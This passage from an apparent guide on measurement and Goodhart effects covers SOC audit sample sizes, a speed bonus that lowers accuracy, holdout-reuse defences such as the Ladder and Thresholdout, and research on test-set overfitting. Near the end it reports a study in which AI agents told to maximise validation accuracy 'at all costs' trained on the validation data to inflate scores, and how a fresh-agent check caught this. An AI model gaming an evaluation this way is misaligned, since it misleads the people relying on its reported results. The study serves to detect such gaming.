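The smallest n that works is 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. At 12 minutes each, reviewing 59 tickets takes about 12 hours.

Dividing three by the share of closures that are wrong gives roughly the number of tickets a manager needs to have checked for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong closure. That is about 300 tickets if 1% are wrong, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are wrong. If a reviewer checks 59 tickets and finds nothing wrong, the manager can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all closures are wrong, but not that all of them are sound.

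This assumes that a computer picks the tickets at random after they are closed, and that automatic closures are included. The reviewer shouldn't see who closed a ticket or what the verdict was. If reviewers wrongly object to 2% of sound closures, a perfect team will appear to have a 2% error rate, so it helps to have two people review some of the same tickets.

An audit of 59 tickets is enough to check a team but not each person in it. Checking ten analysts individually would take 590 reviews, or about 118 hours' work.

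An audit of this size also can't estimate how many attacks the team misses. If one in 10,000 closed tickets hides a real attack, the manager would have to review about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding one. Testing whether the team catches simulated attacks takes much less work.

### When speed rises and accuracy falls

Suppose the median closing time has fallen from 40 to 20 minutes since the bonus began. Reviewers accepted 288 of the 300 tickets they audited before the bonus (96%) and 270 of another 300 they have audited since (90%).

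The fall is 6 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one pair of samples to another, is

√(0.96 × 0.04/300 + 0.90 × 0.10/300) ≈ 0.021

The standard error of the 6-point fall is 2.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 2 to 10 points. It excludes zero, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If the SOC closes 10,000 tickets a month, a 6-point fall means about 600 more wrong closures a month, though the true figure could plausibly be between 200 and 1,000.

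With 59 tickets in each audit, the margin of error would have been about 9 points either way, and the same fall could easily have been due to chance. A sample of 59 can show that wrong closures exist, but it is too small to measure a change of this size.

The test shows that audited accuracy fell, but it can't tell the manager why. There are several possibilities:

| Explanation | How to check it |
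|---|---|
| Analysts are rushing | See whether shifts without the bonus kept their accuracy, and whether the errors are mostly in tickets that analysts closed very quickly |
| Tickets have become harder | Compare accuracy on the same kinds of ticket before and after |
| Reviewers have become stricter | Give them old and new tickets mixed together, with the dates removed |
| New analysts have joined | Compare only people who worked in both periods |
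| A new tool is making mistakes | Compare tickets closed with and without it |

Harder tickets could explain the whole fall in accuracy. Say reviewers accept 98% of closures on easy tickets and 82% on hard ones, both before and after the bonus. If hard tickets were 12.5% of the total before, overall accuracy would be

0.875 × 98% + 0.125 × 82% = 96%

If hard tickets now make up half of the total, overall accuracy is 90%, even though analysts are as accurate as before on each kind. The manager can check for this by weighting the new accuracy figures for easy and hard tickets by the old proportions. If the result is 96%, the change in mix explains the fall, and if it is still about 90%, the cause is something else. The first audit would have contained only about 37 hard tickets, so the manager may need to review more of them.

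However, harder tickets would normally take longer to close, so this explanation works only if something else made analysts faster, perhaps a tool that gathers the evidence for them. Without such a change, rushing is the most likely cause.

Even if analysts are rushing, the manager might accept more mistakes on some tickets in exchange for the time saved. If the average working time per ticket has also fallen by 20 minutes, the team saves about 3,300 hours a month, or between five and six hours for each extra wrong closure. Spending those hours hunting for intruders could be worth a few more mistakes on low-severity alerts. But if the team also does worse on the held-out measure, finding fewer simulated attacks than before, the mistakes are probably doing more harm than the extra hunting does good. In the meantime, the manager should suspend the bonus, because 90% is below the limit the manager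 set in advance.

### Why a held-out test wears out

A held-out test gives a fair estimate only while the people building the system have learned nothing from it. They learn a little about the answers from each score they see.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case. A competition has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and publishes the score of every submission. A competitor submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, and about half of them score above 50% by luck. The competitor keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each retained set is right only slightly more than half the time, but the vote combines these small advantages, so the final answers will get about 61% of the 4,000 questions right. The same method would still score 50% on new questions.

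A team can inflate its score without meaning to. If it keeps every change that raises the score and drops every change that lowers it, some of the changes it keeps will have raised the score only by chance. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) points out that a company's internal benchmark has the same problem if engineers use it repeatedly to choose what to deploy. The first result is a fair test, but by the hundredth, earlier results have shaped the system being tested.

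### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal less. The organiser of the competition handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute its score on the secret data, but don't publish it yet.
2. Compare it with the team's best published score.
3. If it is better by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded, and make it the team's best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

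Under the Ladder, someone who submits random guesses soon stops learning anything, because few guesses beat the best one so far by enough to count. If the organiser instead publishes every score, the worst-case error grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. The Ladder's upper limit on the error grows only with ∛(log(k)/n). Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the first quantity by 10 and the second by about 1.4.

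The margin can be hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each question and requires an average improvement of more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. If there are 4,000 questions and the two submissions differ in correctness on a tenth of them, s is about 0.32, so the new submission must be better by about half a percentage point, or 20 questions.

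They first tested this version against the random-guess attack, which biased its scores only slightly but badly inflated those from the ordinary method. They then ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. That competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the result shows only that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest.

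The Ladder has drawbacks too. A team that makes ten small but real improvements may see no change in its score until they add up. A competitor can also open several accounts and combine what it learns from them. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### The reusable holdout

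The Ladder keeps track of the best score. An analyst may want to ask many other questions of a held-out set, such as whether a particular variable predicts the outcome. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through the algorithm:

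1. The analyst asks for a quantity, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. It checks whether the two answers differ by more than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, with a little random noise added.
4. If they don't, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the held-out data roughly agrees.
5. If they do, it returns the held-out answer with some noise added, and subtracts one from a budget.
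6. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The held-out data remains usable much longer if the analyst rarely overfits. The noise keeps any single record from affecting an answer much, an approach that comes from research on database privacy.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with no real pattern to find. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen at random from two equally likely classes. An analyst picked the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then built a model from the best 500. On the ordinary held-out set, the model appeared to be more than 63% accurate, though its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

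The mathematical guarantee requires much more data than that. Even with a budget of one, the published theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out records to keep the answers to 100 questions within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence. If the analyst had fixed all 100 questions in advance, about 415 records would be enough. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and the looser ones in their experiment worked well. But anyone who uses looser settings is relying on experience instead of the proof.

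Neither method is much use to a SOC with 20 simulated attacks, because the sample is already too small. The SOC should write new attacks instead.

### How much reuse has mattered

These methods guard against the worst case, but ordinary reuse of a test set has proved much less harmful. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, yet the best models also did well on newly collected ones. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that fresh test data also revealed little overfitting in about 100 Kaggle competitions.

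Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each of eight types of model per benchmark, they tried 30 combinations of settings at a time and chose the best, using either separate validation data or the test set itself, which textbooks forbid. Choosing on the test set raised the average score by between 0.1 and 2.8 percentage points. When they chose settings this way for every model, only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places in the rankings, and the top model stayed first on all five benchmarks.

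But when only one model at a time had the advantage of being tuned on the test set, and its rivals were tuned on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. Chatbot Arena's private testing caused the same problem.

Fregonara and colleagues tried settings at random, without learning from earlier scores, so a search that did learn from them could inflate results further. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined many hyperparameter searches and found overtuning in about 40% of them, meaning that the search chose settings that looked better on validation data but did worse on new data.

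AI agents now run searches like these. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave Claude-based agents eight tasks, such as training models to classify images or predict text. The agents tried many ideas and received a validation score for each. Their scores on a further hidden set kept pace with their validation scores, so there was no sign of overfitting. In another version, the agents learned only whether each attempt beat the best so far. They did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks, which suggests that this strict form of the Ladder does little harm to performance.

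It also gives a usable guarantee. If an agent makes at most 50 attempts and at most seven of them count as improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers leading to the seventh improvement. Each sequence is another chance for a lucky result, but the margin of error grows very slowly with the number of sequences. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

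When the researchers instead told the agents to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and let them see the validation data, some agents trained on it directly. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. Bertran and colleagues detected this by summarising the agent's strategy in at most 128 tokens and giving the summary to a fresh agent that had only the training data. A good strategy usually worked again, but an advantage gained by memorising the validation data disappeared. The check caught all 38 cases and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

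How much pressure people or agents are under, and what they can see, seem to matter more than how often they check. An evaluator who uses a held-out test for occasional honest comparisons can probably reuse it for years. If money or a training run depends on the result, the evaluator should keep the answers out of reach, reveal only whether a system has improved, log every use, and save an untouched set for the most important decisions.

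### Retiring a target

Manheim recommends setting a review date for each measure and listing events that would trigger an earlier review. The manager might review the closing-time target every six months, and also after a change of ticketing software or a breach of the accuracy limit.

Recalibrating the target is enough if the measure still tracks the goal but conditions have changed. For example, a new tool might halve the time every investigation takes without affecting accuracy. A 30-minute limit would then be too easy to meet, and the manager could lower it.

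Replacing a measure makes more sense if raising it no longer helps with the goal, or if nearly everyone has reached the top of the scale, as happened with the detection scores of security products.

A measure that people have learned to game may still be worth watching. Manheim compares it to an odd noise from a car engine. A driver can rarely identify the fault from the noise, but it is a very good sign that there is one. He also suggests using performance figures to find out who is doing well and who is struggling, so that those doing well can help the others. In the SOC, the manager would remove the bonus but keep recording closing times, and investigate if they suddenly doubled.

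A manager can easily drop a target officially while people keep working toward it. In the experiments on surrogation, people kept pursuing a measure after the reward for it had ended. If the manager still mentions closing times in appraisals, analysts will reasonably conclude that the target still exists. A measure meant only to inform can also become a target. Manheim describes a British reading test that researchers had validated for finding young children who needed help, and that was soon used to judge schools and teachers.

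Removing the bonus is also a useful experiment. If audited accuracy returns to 96% within a few months while the mix of tickets stays the same, the bonus was probably causing the errors. If accuracy stays at 90%, the manager should look again at the tickets, the reviewers and the tools, though the analysts' habits may just be slow to change.

If a new measure replaces an old one, the manager should run both for a while. Suppose the old system starts the clock when a ticket opens, and the new one starts it when the alert fires. Over two months, the old median is 20 minutes and the new one is 26. If the new median later falls to 24, the team is closing tickets about 2 minutes faster, but someone who compared 24 with the old 20 would think it had become slower. Adding 6 minutes to all the old figures would be a rough correction at best, because the delay between the alert and the ticket may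 have been different in earlier years.

Keeping the raw times of each event is better, because the manager can then recalculate the old figures under the new definition. Similarly, for audits, the manager can keep a fixed set of perhaps 100 old tickets and have each new reviewer judge them, to see how much of a change in accuracy comes from the reviewer. If there is no way to connect the old and new figures, the chart should show them as separate lines with a gap between them.
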